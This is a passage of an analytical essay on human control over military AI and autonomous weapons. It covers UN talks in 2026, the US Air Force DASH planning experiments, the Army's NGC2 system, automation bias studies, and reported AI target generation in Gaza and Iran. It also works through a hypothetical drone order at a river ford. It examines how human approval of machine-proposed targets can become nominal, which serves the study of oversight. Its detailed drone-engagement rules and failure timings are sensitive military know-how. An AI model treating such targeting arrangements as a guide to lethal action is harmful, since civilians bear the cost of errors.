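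Stop Killer Robots complained that states had "substantially diluted" three years of work in the last hours, according to *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times. The coalition's director, Nicole van Rooijen, was more positive about the central point, telling reporters that the text reaffirmed the need for substantial human control, according to Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026). An article on the Lieber Institute's site judged that the report did "little more than reiterate" existing law.

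Timing remains the hardest part of the disagreement. Human Rights Watch (2025) had argued that people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before". Its reason was proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Both the expected harm and the advantage can change within minutes. This is a strong argument against launching a weapon that searches for targets for several days, but a weaker one against a weapon that defends a ship at sea for thirty seconds. The phrase "not long before" does not specify how much time may pass between the human decision and the attack.

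### The November 2026 Review Conference

The CCW's member states met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the report. In a joint appeal, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed treaty negotiations, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries supported binding rules. The proposal failed because the CCW decides by consensus among its 128 parties, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it.

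Delegates argued for hours overnight over a few words, and the talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday, InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reported. Russian procedural objections had already forced the organisers to cancel some formal sessions. One diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the result disappointing but said it could have been much worse.

States gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028. According to the Turkish outlet Anews, the group is to develop an instrument on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it will recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.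 It reminded states that 163 of them had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, Anews reported.

The result resembles what Washington had asked for in September, when the US delegate praised the report, proposed a multi-year mandate with more meetings and specialist subgroups, and wanted the group to clarify how existing IHL applies. Russia had said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to choose its own form. The new mandate goes a little further than the discussion forum Russia preferred, because it is supposed to produce an instrument, but either country can still block a binding one in 2028. Supporters of a treaty could turn to the General Assembly, which does not need consensus, but the main military powers might ignore the resulting rules.

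### One drone under several rules

In a hypothetical case, B Company's commander sends out a drone with one warhead to destroy artillery on the far bank. She has checked that no civilians are in the two-kilometre square where it will search. The drone has no radio link, and a timer disarms it after two hours. The table gives a rough assessment of this case under each standard.

| Standard | Does the launch meet it? | Why |
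|---|---|---|
| Procedural control, in doctrine | Yes | She set the area, time and type of target before launch |
| Control as feedback and correction, in doctrine | No | She gets no reports and cannot redirect the drone |
| Directive 3000.09 | Probably | She had time to judge, provided that the drone has passed its tests and reviews |
| Rolling text of December 2025 | Probably | A human checked the law, and the drone has limits and disarms itself |
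| Final report of September 2026 | Probably | Delegates described indirect control as sufficient |
| The ICRC's proposals | Perhaps | Guns are military by nature, but she must be able to foresee what the drone will do |
| Human Rights Watch's standard of 2025 | Doubtful | The drone may strike nearly two hours after her decision |

"Responsible chain of command and control" adds fairly little to doctrine, which already requires a chain of human commanders. The limits on area, duration and targets are what doctrine calls control measures. The requirement for a human legal assessment goes further, because it specifies what a person must consider before launch, while doctrine mostly specifies who that person is and whom they answer to. The ICRC's ban on targeting people directly goes further still, because no definition of command or control contains anything like it. An army could satisfy every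 definition while using an autonomous drone to find and attack soldiers.

Doctrine is more demanding in one respect, because it expects a commander to find out whether her order had the effect she wanted and to correct what went wrong. The December text requires ways to investigate possible violations of the law, but it contains no general duty to learn what an autonomous weapon hit. After the timer runs out, the company commander would still have to send somebody across the river to check what the weapon hit.

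## Software that does staff work

NATO doctrine gives the staff much of the daily work of control, so software that collects reports or drafts orders mostly takes over work the staff already did for the commander. Whether she keeps control depends on which tasks the software takes over and what she can still do about the results.

Software informs a commander's decision if it adds to what she knows. It shapes the decision if it determines which options she considers or how they look to her. It replaces the decision if something takes effect without anyone having chosen it.

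### Five staff tasks

Fusing reports into one picture mainly informs the commander, but it also shapes her decision, because someone or something has to judge whether two reports of a gun on the far bank describe one gun or two. An intelligence sergeant used to make that judgement and could explain it. When software makes it, she sees only one symbol on a screen, and if there are really two guns, she will plan against half the enemy's artillery. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had a similar problem, because their screen showed the aircraft as a missile.

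Software that proposes courses of action, which are alternative plans for the same task, shapes the commander's decision. When the bridge turned out to be damaged, the brigade staff offered a repair and a ford. Software that offered six ways to repair the bridge would have given the commander more options but left out the ford, which she chose. She could have asked for other options, but only if she suspected that something was missing. Human staffs also shape decisions this way, and have long steered generals towards one plan by presenting it with two bad ones.

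Software that nominates targets goes further, because a nomination combines a claim of fact (those vehicles are guns) with a proposal to attack. If the officer cannot check the claim and approves nearly every nomination, the software has in effect replaced the officer's decision.

Orders are drafted after the commander decides, and the drafting affects what subordinates understand. A commander's spoken decision leaves gaps, such as the exact start time or who guards the prisoners, and whoever writes the order fills them. Software can fill them with plausible text, and these additions will go unnoticed unless somebody reads the draft closely. The intent paragraph, which Slim always drafted himself, is the worst part to leave to software.

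Software that tracks execution informs the commander, and its alerts influence where her staff look. A program that followed B Company's position would have shown the task completed on time, at half past three, but nothing about the trucks. A program that also sends a lost truck back to its route automates a decision that the watch officer used to make and that few commanders would want to make themselves.

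In *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, the U.S. Army says it wants AI to process data quickly, inform commanders' decisions, reduce the mental burden on soldiers and speed up the "fires kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. A faster kill chain leaves commanders less time to make the decisions the software is supposed to inform.

### The DASH experiments

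The best public figures on machine planning come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments in Las Vegas. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first, which took place in April 2025. Software teams build tools for one small part of battle management (directing aircraft and weapons during a fight), and military operators try them out. In May 2026 the Air Force combined the tools from the first three experiments in a larger one called MASH.

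| Experiment | What the software did | People alone | With software | Unusable plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Matched weapons to targets | About 16 minutes for 3 options | About 8 seconds for 10 options | 30% for one tool |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generated whole courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 52% for people, 3% for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identified possible actions, matched weapons and generated courses of action | 50 to 60 minutes for one tasking | Five or six taskings in the same time | No figure; analysis still under way in July 2026 |

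In DASH 2, six company teams and one military team watched crews work without machine help, then built their tools in two weeks. The final test compared crews with and without the software. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software was about as accurate as people and produced 30 times as many options. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. One tool's recommendations were valid 70 per cent of the time, and a single adjustment would have raised that above 90 per cent.

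Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force was more cautious. He gave The War Zone the timings in the table and a much smaller ratio of options, ten to three, for its article *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He added that not all the machine's plans were viable. Some, for example, proposed an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. An experienced weapons officer would probably catch that mistake, but not if she had to read 300 plans.

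The most impressive result came from DASH 3, in which operators from the United States, Canada and the UK worked on problems such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 48 per cent of the human plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97 per cent of the best tool's plans.

The comparison favours the software in several ways. It sets the best of several tools against people's typical performance. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives scores for the other tools or the number of plans behind the percentages. The organisers deliberately gave the operators problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic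 warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, including the commander's intent and tables of weapon data. People forgot some of it, unlike the best tools. But the company behind the 97 per cent had reworked every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative parts so that its software could use them. A staff at war would have to do that work too, and the reported time of "under a minute" does not appear to include it.

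The experiment also left out much of what makes planning hard. The data were unclassified approximations, and people added the effects of weather by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to reach an executable plan. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

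DASH 3 shows that good software with well-prepared data can beat people at an unfamiliar planning task under time pressure. Many sceptics would have expected less, and a real war would involve many unfamiliar tasks.

The evidence from MASH is thinner. The speed figure comes from one captain, quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, who compared his team's work with the tool to its work a week earlier, when the team had less practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that early trends resembled the previous successes. He explained that a battle manager has no authority to launch a cyber attack but prepares the options for the general, as any good staff officer would. He wants computers to do that preparation.

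None of the published DASH results show how often operators accepted a bad plan from the software, which is the most important question for control. Henley's account of DASH 3 reports that operators' trust grew during the experiment. One lieutenant found some of the plans to be "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Growing trust is welcome if operators can tell which parts of those plans need fixing.

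### Next Generation Command and Control

The Army has been testing a much larger system with whole divisions. Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) has four layers: radios and satellite links, computing hardware, a shared store of data, and the applications that soldiers use. The 4th Infantry Division began trying one version in monthly exercises in August 2025, while the 25th tried another. In one of these exercises, in February, howitzer crews fired live rounds and the division showed how it could use the system's artillery software (Walker, 2026, *Army leaders discuss operationalizing NGC2*).

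The main trial took place in July 2026, when about 10,000 soldiers spent ten days in the Mojave Desert against a force playing the enemy. A DefenseScoop reporter was there for four days (*‘Ready, but not done’*, 2026). Soldiers generally liked the live tracking of friendly positions and some of the AI applications. They also reported that some applications did not show all the data they needed, and that equipment overheated and lost its connection fairly often. Some soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. The division's commander called the system "ready, but not done".

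Missing data matters more in software than on paper maps because it can be harder to notice. A clerk with no report from C Company leaves a visible blank, but an application may show the company where it was an hour ago, in the same colour as every other unit. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that the platform combines more than 40 applications and could become one of the military's most attractive targets for hackers. An enemy who could move symbols on the commander's screen could mislead her without interfering with her authority.

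In August 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, warned about the programme's schedule and cost. Its report, *Army Modernization* (2026), did not cover the quality of the software's advice. The Army had a tentative goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of the 2032 fiscal year, but no schedule showing which units would get the system each year after 2027. It had asked for about $3.3 billion for 2026 but had not estimated the total cost over the system's life. The full set for the 4th Infantry Division alone cost more than $1 billion. GAO recommended that the Army produce a detailed schedule and a preliminary estimate of the full cost, and the Pentagon agreed with both recommendations. Ceder (2026), in *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*, reported in October that the pace still depended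 on resources.

GAO also summarises the Army test command's findings from an exercise in January and February 2026. The testers saw progress in the AI applications and found the communications resilient, though "not stressed to the fullest capacity". They left most testing on jammed or degraded networks for later. Soldiers may like the system on a working network and still find that it fails in the conditions the Army is buying it for. The trials also had a different purpose from the DASH experiments. They tested whether the system worked for a division in the field, not whether it improved the commander's decisions.

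### Automation bias

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, first released in 2023, reports one of the largest experiments on automation bias (trusting a machine too readily) in a military setting. Its 9,000 participants in nine countries were members of the public, not soldiers. They judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, with varying assurances of its quality, and could change their answer.

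People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore move soldiers from slight distrust to overreliance.

*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, describes a harsher test. More than 500 participants saw a rapid series of images, decided whether one of them had shown an enemy or a civilian, and chose whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, so its advice was worthless. When it disagreed, most people reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell sharply. These participants weren't soldiers either, and no lives were at stake, but the images passed too quickly for them to be certain, as much military information does.

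Professionals can also trust software too little. The War Zone describes a test in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help, because he was convinced it would endanger him. An army therefore has to teach its officers when a particular tool is likely to be wrong, rather than tell everyone to trust software less. Learning this takes practice with the tool's actual mistakes.

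### Target lists in Gaza and Iran

Israel has used software to help produce targets in Gaza. Its military announced in November 2023 that a system called the Gospel let it generate targets quickly with automatic tools.

The dispute is mostly over a second system, Lavender. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the number depended on where the army set the threshold. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly checking that the target was a man. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten, which would mean some 3,700 mistaken names if both figures were right.

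The Israeli military denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Some of this directly contradicts the officers' account, but the requirement for independent examination may not, because officers could have spent only 20 seconds on a target despite the rule. Logs showing who approved each target and how quickly would resolve much of the dispute, but the military has not published them.

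In the 2026 campaign against Iran, US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and more than 13,000 in 38 days by US Central Command's count. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Patricia Brennan, a serving US Air Force officer, describes Palantir's Maven Smart System as central to the campaign. Maven combined intelligence from many sources to identify and prioritise targets, and Anthropic's language model Claude provided a further layer of reasoning. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI had helped reduce processes that took hours or days to seconds.

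These figures do not show how many of the targets came from software, how many proposals people rejected, or how many strikes hit the wrong thing. Cooper's remark is about how long a process takes, not how long anyone spent on a decision. A machine might search a million images in seconds and leave an analyst either an hour or only seconds to study the result. Brennan herself argues that analysts must know when to question the machine.

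### What an approval has to include

Officials usually answer such worries by arguing that an officer remains in control if nothing happens without her approval. Ohlund, for example, says that the DASH tools still allow humans "to make the final decisions on the battlefield".

Requiring an officer's approval keeps a named person accountable and gives that person a chance to stop a mistake. But an officer who approves every proposal has the same effect on events as no officer, and refusing some proposals may not reduce the error rate either. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, of which ten are wrong. If one officer refuses ten at random, on average nine wrong targets remain among the 90 she approves, and the error rate is still 10 per cent. If another refuses eight of the wrong targets and two of the right ones, two errors remain in 90, or about 2 per cent. Both officers have the same refusal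 rate, so that figure alone doesn't show which of them is catching errors.

To be the second officer, she has to know what the proposal is based on and how old the information is. A symbol marked "gun, 94%" doesn't tell her either of these. She also needs to know what kinds of mistakes the software makes in conditions like today's, which civilians are nearby, and what the rules of engagement allow. Ideally she also gets evidence from outside the software, for example by calling the company that can see the vehicles.

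In DASH 3, operators under pressure produced usable plans less than half the time, so it is doubtful that they would reliably spot the 3 per cent of the machine's plans that are bad. They might, since checking a plan is often easier than inventing one, but nobody should assume so without a test.

The time needed is partly simple arithmetic. Let *N* be the number of proposals, *t* the time a proper check takes, *P* the number of qualified people and *H* the time they have. Then everyone can do the job properly only if

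*N* × *t* ≤ *P* × *H*

If a proper check takes ten minutes, checking a thousand targets in a day takes about 167 hours of work, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. A large headquarters could manage that, and it may have checked many targets weeks before a war, so the first day's total in Iran does not prove that anyone rushed. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all thousand in under six hours. The formula also does not account for urgency, since an extra person is no help if a missile will arrive in 30 seconds.

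Finally, the officer needs alternatives to approving a strike. She should be able to refuse, wait, ask for another look or choose a different weapon, without any of these counting against her. If she must justify each refusal in writing but can approve by pressing a button, her superiors have biased the choice toward approval. The default also matters. If the software strikes unless somebody objects, a strike can go ahead while she is away from her desk, just as if she had approved it.

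Even a careful approver controls only the proposals that reach her. Someone has already set the minimum confidence score at which the software lists a vehicle, and lowering that threshold from 90 to 70 per cent could affect every strike that day. The commander should set the threshold herself, or at least know who did.

Armies can test whether human approval works by putting known mistakes in the target list and counting how many the approvers catch. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, sometimes adding a false image of a gun to an X-ray. An army would have to make sure that nobody could fire on a planted target. The results would be better evidence of control than a statement that a human makes the final decision.

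### The case for the software

Without the software, a commander relies on late reports, tired officers and whatever plan there was time to write. The human score in DASH 3 shows how poor a hurried plan can be. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), General LaNeve says command and control is still about "a commander understanding the fight and acting on it", and that NGC2 helps to close the gap between understanding and acting. An accurate picture of where a commander's own companies are could prevent one unit from accidentally shelling another.

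The clearest benefit from the Iran campaign was defensive. *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) quotes Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the US Air Force's special operations command, as saying that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft". Brennan gives his figures: intelligence about threats used to take 20 or 30 minutes to reach the cockpit and now took two or three seconds. This is a commander's own estimate, but it is easy to believe. The use also suits the software well, because a false warning usually costs the crew a few minutes' detour rather than causing a death, as a false target does.

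The claim that software frees time for judgement is harder to assess, because the time saved can also go to completing more tasks. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports an argument by Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force Research Laboratory that a well-designed team of people and machines frees up an operator's attention, but it gives no figures. The captain at MASH described using his tool to complete five or six taskings in an hour, rather than finishing one in about ten minutes and spending the other fifty considering whether it was the right one. The Army Secretary, Dan Driscoll, also stressed speed, saying of NGC2 that the side that can find a target, process the data and strike "the fastest, wins".

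He may be right about some battles, because a gun crew that fires first often survives. But an army that uses the saved time to act sooner can't also count it as extra time for judgement. A commander who wants officers to have that extra time will have to limit how many proposals each one receives per hour, because otherwise a faster tool just brings the next proposal sooner.

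## What the definitions require when machines act

When drones pick their own targets, no officer approves the targets one by one, so the commander's control has to come from what she arranged beforehand and what she can still do from a distance. Doctrine has no checklist for this because its writers had human subordinates in mind. But the definitions of command and control assume certain conditions around those subordinates, and seven of them seem just as necessary for machines. An army could meet all seven on paper and still have very little control, so each one needs a test that the army could fail.

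### Seven requirements and their tests

A named person must hold authority over the system. Command belongs to an individual, so "the drone cell" cannot hold it. The best evidence is an order that names one officer, and agreement on who she is among everyone who might need her. If the drone operator, the neighbouring artillery officer and the night shift give three different names when asked who can stop the drones, the army has not met this requirement, even if its organisation chart is clear. It has also not met it if the named officer can launch the drones but has to call a contractor to change what they attack.

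The order also has to state which decisions the software may make. NATO tells commanders who delegate to state their restrictions clearly and to identify the decisions they keep. Strictly speaking, commanders delegate only to people, but software that chooses between two tanks is still making a decision. The U.S. Army bars commanders from delegating a few things even to their staff, including their intent, the mission statement and their critical information requirements, so it would be odd to let software write those. An army meets the requirement to limit the software's decisions if an engineer can point to the setting that enforces each restriction, and if the drone does not attack a target just outside the limits in a trial. An order to "operate within the rules of engagement" may not restrict the software at all if the factory settings are unchanged.

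In NATO's terms, a commander can "regain" authority by stepping in during the task, or "retain" it, in a slightly odd use of the word, by taking it back once the subordinate has finished. A commander needs a working link to regain authority over a drone, but can retain it without one if the drone stops when its time is up.

The commander's intent has to be stated as objectives and limits specific enough that two officers watching the same trial would agree on whether the drone kept to them. "No tank crosses before noon" is specific enough, unlike "avoid unnecessary harm." The drone also has to store these limits on board, since the U.S. Army wants orders that still work when communication is intermittent. Evidence that the drone obeys its limits should include trials in which a limit had to prevent an attack and did, because software that can restate the commander's intent in good English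 may still fail to follow it.

Commanders need reports that show when a machine has departed from its order. A drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank will report that it destroyed a tank, so someone else has to check what it hit. Green status lights and live video that nobody is watching are little evidence that a departure would be noticed. An army can test this by staging a departure without warning the staff and timing how long the news takes to reach an officer who can act on it.

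Under doctrine, control should include correction, so someone must also be able to correct or stop the drones before an error exceeds what the commander can tolerate. Showing this requires measuring how long a correction or stop takes in bad conditions with the link down, because a laboratory bench test shows only that the stop button works.

After a mission, people have to assess what the drones did. The U.S. Army values records partly because people can misremember or forget what they told each other. A useful record of a drone mission shows what each attack hit and comes from a source other than the drone. The best sign of a real assessment is that somebody changed a limit on the drones before the next mission, or wrote down why it should stay the same. A count of destroyed vehicles isn't evidence that people learned from the mission.

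Finally, one person has to be answerable at every point in a mission, because a commander who delegates keeps the responsibility. The commander may go off shift or be killed during a mission of several hours, so the army needs handovers without gaps, in which each successor knows which drones are in the air and what limits they operate under.

The person who answers for an action must also have been able to refuse it. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) borrows the phrase "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a system they could not really influence. She calls a soldier in that position a "cooked" apple, as distinct from a bad one. A signature on a launch form does not show whether the person who signed it had any real influence over the system.

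### Twelve drones at a ford

In a hypothetical case, the enemy wants to bring tanks back across a ford north of the brigade's bridge. The brigade commander has a squadron of twelve armed drones, each with two missiles, and wants them to deny the ford to the enemy from six in the morning until noon. Hills and jamming cut the link to the drones for up to 20 minutes at a time. Military police have closed the road to the ford, but people from a nearby village can still walk there across the fields. It would take them at least 35 minutes to come within blast range.

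The key lines of her order might read like this:

> **Purpose.** The division needs until noon to move its guns behind the ridge. No enemy armour is to cross the north ford before then. The villagers must not be harmed.
>
> **Command.** Major Reyes commands the drones from 0600 to 1200. If she cannot act, Captain Holm takes over and tells brigade.
>
> **Targets.** The drones may attack only tracked armoured vehicles that are in the water or on the two ramps.
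>
> **Rate.** At least ten minutes must pass between any two attacks by the group as a whole.
>
> **Decisions I keep.** Only I may add a type of target, enlarge the area, extend the time or shorten the interval.
>
> **Reports.** B Company watches the village. Interrupt me if anyone sets out for the river, if a drone attacks outside these limits, or if we lose the link for more than 20 minutes.
>
> **Stopping.** Major Reyes, Captain Holm or the duty operator may stop the drones without asking. Only I may start them again.
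>
> **Afterwards.** B Company photographs every wreck before dark. The drones do not fly again until Major Reyes and I have seen the pictures.

The order sets the same kinds of limits as the rolling text of the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. It leaves the software to choose which drone attacks which vehicle, and exactly when.

The wording of the rate affects how many attacks the drones can make during an outage. The commander wants at most six attacks an hour. If the order set a quota of six an hour, the drones could make all six in one 20-minute outage. If it set a ten-minute interval for each drone, twelve drones could make two attacks each and fire all 24 missiles. With one ten-minute interval for the whole group, the drones can make only two attacks in an outage.

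The drones have to keep to a shared interval even when brigade cannot reach them, so they need a short-range link among themselves. They could use a method from single-track railways, where a driver could enter a stretch of line only if he held its token. Only the drone with the electronic token may fire, and after firing it must keep the token for ten minutes before passing it on. If the enemy shoots down the drone with the token, the others hold fire until brigade issues a new one. This pause might let a tank through, but it cannot cause extra attacks.

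The commander has to decide whether she can accept two attacks that nobody can stop, and here she probably can. The most likely mistake is an attack on a tracked excavator in the ford, which would be terrible for the driver but is not very likely because the police have closed the ford to traffic. She worries more about the villagers, because the drones search for tanks and their software does not respond to people walking across a field.

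### If the outage doubles

Suppose villagers set out for the river, and the link fails just as Major Reyes sends the order to stop. The table shows how many minutes each step takes.

| Step | 20-minute outage | 40-minute outage |
|---|---|---|
| B Company sees the villagers and reports | 2 | 2 |
| The staff check and Major Reyes decides | 4 | 4 |
| The stop order waits for the link | 20 | 40 |
| The drones receive it and obey | 1 | 1 |
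| Total | 27 | 47 |
| Time before the villagers are in danger | 35 | 35 |
| Result | 8 minutes to spare | 12 minutes too late |

In those 12 minutes the drones could make two attacks with villagers nearby. The means to stop in time is therefore the first requirement to fail, and it fails as soon as an outage exceeds 28 minutes (35 − 7).

The other requirements are less affected. Major Reyes is still in command, the limits have not changed, and B Company's report still arrives within two minutes because it comes by a different radio. For 33 minutes she would know that villagers were walking towards the ford but be unable to call off the drones. She could send soldiers to turn the villagers back, and a good staff would have planned for that. Reporting is the next most affected requirement, since the drones might make four attacks before brigade heard about any of them.

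One more line in the order would help:

> **Lost contact.** If the drones receive nothing from brigade for 20 minutes, they hold fire until Major Reyes or I clear them to resume.

With this line, the drones can make at most two attacks during a 40-minute outage, and they stop attacking before the villagers arrive. But the ford is then open for the rest of the outage. If a tank can cross every two minutes, ten could cross in 20 minutes, and an enemy who learned the rule would jam the link to get tanks across. The extra line prevents the failure of control but could cause the mission to fail. The commander would need guns or anti-tank missiles to cover the ford until the link returns. If she has none, she has to decide whether twelve drones with a poor link were the right force for the job.

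### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven approach the same problem through theories of moral responsibility. They propose two conditions for meaningful human control.

Under the *tracking* condition, a system has to respond to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people in the circumstances. Checking this means asking what the system would have done if the facts had been different. For example, one piece of software seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly, but it was actually detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

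The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects. The usual illustration is a drunk driver. He may be too drunk to be responsible at the moment of the crash, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink.

Tracking reveals a gap in the order for the ford. Suppose a tank stalls in midstream and its crew climb out with their hands up. The law of war forbids attacking people who are surrendering, but the order still lets a drone fire because the tank is a tracked armoured vehicle in the water. Someone testing the order line by line could miss this, because the drone would be obeying every line. For the villagers, tracking gives the same answer as the timetable. The drones alone don't respond to them, but the drones, soldiers and radios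 together do, as long as no outage lasts longer than 28 minutes.

In one respect, the tracing condition is stricter than doctrine, which holds a commander responsible whether or not she understands her equipment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see a gap if the programmers know the software's weaknesses but think its use is not their responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the software. An army could check for this by having Major Reyes predict what the drones will do before each trial. If she is often wrong, having her name on the order does not satisfy the tracing condition.

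In other respects their account is looser. The person whose reasons the system tracks can be a designer or a legislator outside the chain of command. Under their conditions, a commander who knowingly uses a drone to break the law also has meaningful control of it. That seems right as a description of control, but it means that control should not be treated as a guarantee of good conduct. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, also found an ambiguity in the framework that he thought needed resolving before designers could fully use it.

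### Control spread across the targeting process

*Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) argues that understanding human control should start with how armed forces actually choose and attack targets. Ekelhof's 2018 ICRC post, *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control*, objects that the debate usually focuses narrowly on people's relationship with the weapon itself. Much of the control comes earlier, in deciding what to attack, with which weapon and under what conditions.

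On Ekelhof's approach, the drones at the ford were under control even when the link dropped, because people had already settled most of what the drones could do. An intelligence officer had judged that the enemy would come with tanks, a planner had drawn the area, a legal adviser had checked it, and somebody had chosen missiles small enough not to reach the village. Someone watching only Major Reyes at her screen would miss nearly all of these decisions, and might conclude that the drones were out of control whenever the link dropped.

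Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concluded from a similar argument that a state may lawfully use such weapons in many situations if it follows steps like NATO's and people still make the critical decisions about when and how to use them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can come well before the attack, but they doubt that commanders will always manage the necessary checks. On top of her other work, a general would have to weigh factors such as the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, the risk of enemy tampering and the training of its operators.

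A targeting process can also go out of date. If the outage at the ford doubles, the villagers are no longer safe, even though everyone in the process did their job as well as before. Ekelhof could fairly answer that a sound process would have set a maximum outage and planned for a longer one. Someone must then be responsible for that maximum, and when six people each contribute part of the process, each may assume that another is responsible. Doctrine addresses this by making one commander responsible for the whole process.

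The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* argues that proposed elements of such control often repeat what the law of war already requires, such as gathering information before an attack. The seven requirements are open to the same criticism, since they come from duties commanders already have. They add only a demand for evidence, which is the part that an army that believes it is in control is most likely to fail.

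### Devitt's advance control directives

Devitt's proposal is the closest of the three to a military order. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. An *advance control directive* would govern a machine for a stated period when nobody can reach it.

The directive comes at the end of a long planning process. A commander works through scenarios with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts until she knows how the system behaves. The simulation slows events down for a system that acts in milliseconds, so that she can consider each decision, and speeds them up for an undersea drone that does almost nothing for weeks, so that she stays alert.

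The order for the ford covers several of the nine kinds of content Devitt suggests, including the missions the drones may carry out, the commander's goals and the lines of responsibility. It omits others, such as what the drones can do, the weather they need and how to recover a damaged one. These are useful reminders, since fog is common on rivers in the early morning and nobody had told Major Reyes what the drones do in it.

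Devitt's proposal is weakest on correction. She takes the eight functions of command that van Creveld identified and assigns part of each to the planners before the mission and part to the machine during it. For the last function, monitoring through feedback, the machine records its actions during the mission and hands over the record when contact returns, so nobody can correct anything until then. This follows from her aim of dealing with periods when people cannot intervene. A directive for 20 minutes of silence would still need to specify what happens after those 20 minutes.

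Devitt acknowledges that the medical model has a poor record. Researchers have found plenty of evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness rarely follows the course that patient and doctor discussed. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, cannot change its mind about the agreement, and that planners can restrict it to a few well-understood functions. The restriction helps, but the machine's inability to change its mind is less reassuring. Patients often change their minds for good reasons, and a tank crew's surrender is a good reason to change the plan.

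Devitt also thinks the work may suit a different kind of officer, who enjoys detail and hypothetical scenarios and needs less courage under fire. If so, the person who writes the directive may not be the person in command during the operation. She suggests that the higher commander should have to understand the directive and accept ultimate responsibility for it. At the ford, the brigade commander would have to be able to explain the ten-minute interval herself.

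### Does combat outrun correction?

A critic could object that the case depends on events at the ford unfolding slowly, whereas missiles arrive in seconds and a force that waits for people to notice, decide and intervene will lose to one that doesn't. Devitt accepts much of this. Training can speed up a soldier's gut reactions but can't make careful reasoning much faster, so she proposes doing that reasoning before the battle.

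That works if the commander can foresee the choices well enough. Under the seven requirements, nobody has to correct each attack as it happens, and the drones at the ford may fire at any speed once the ten minutes are up. If there is a period when nobody can correct an error in time, the commander has to make sure that any error made then is tolerable. A ship that defends itself against missiles over open sea for 30 seconds can meet this condition.

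Sari (2026) writes in *Target Selection by AWS* that forces have so far mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. He expects better sensors and machine learning to extend their use to more varied targets and surroundings. The objection that control takes too long is strongest in those settings, but accepting it is also most dangerous there. An army that keeps to the requirements will sometimes have to use a slower weapon or leave a ford open, and it may lose people. The critics are right about that, but a commander's need to use a weapon quickly does not mean she controls it.

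### Nobody tests lieutenants like this

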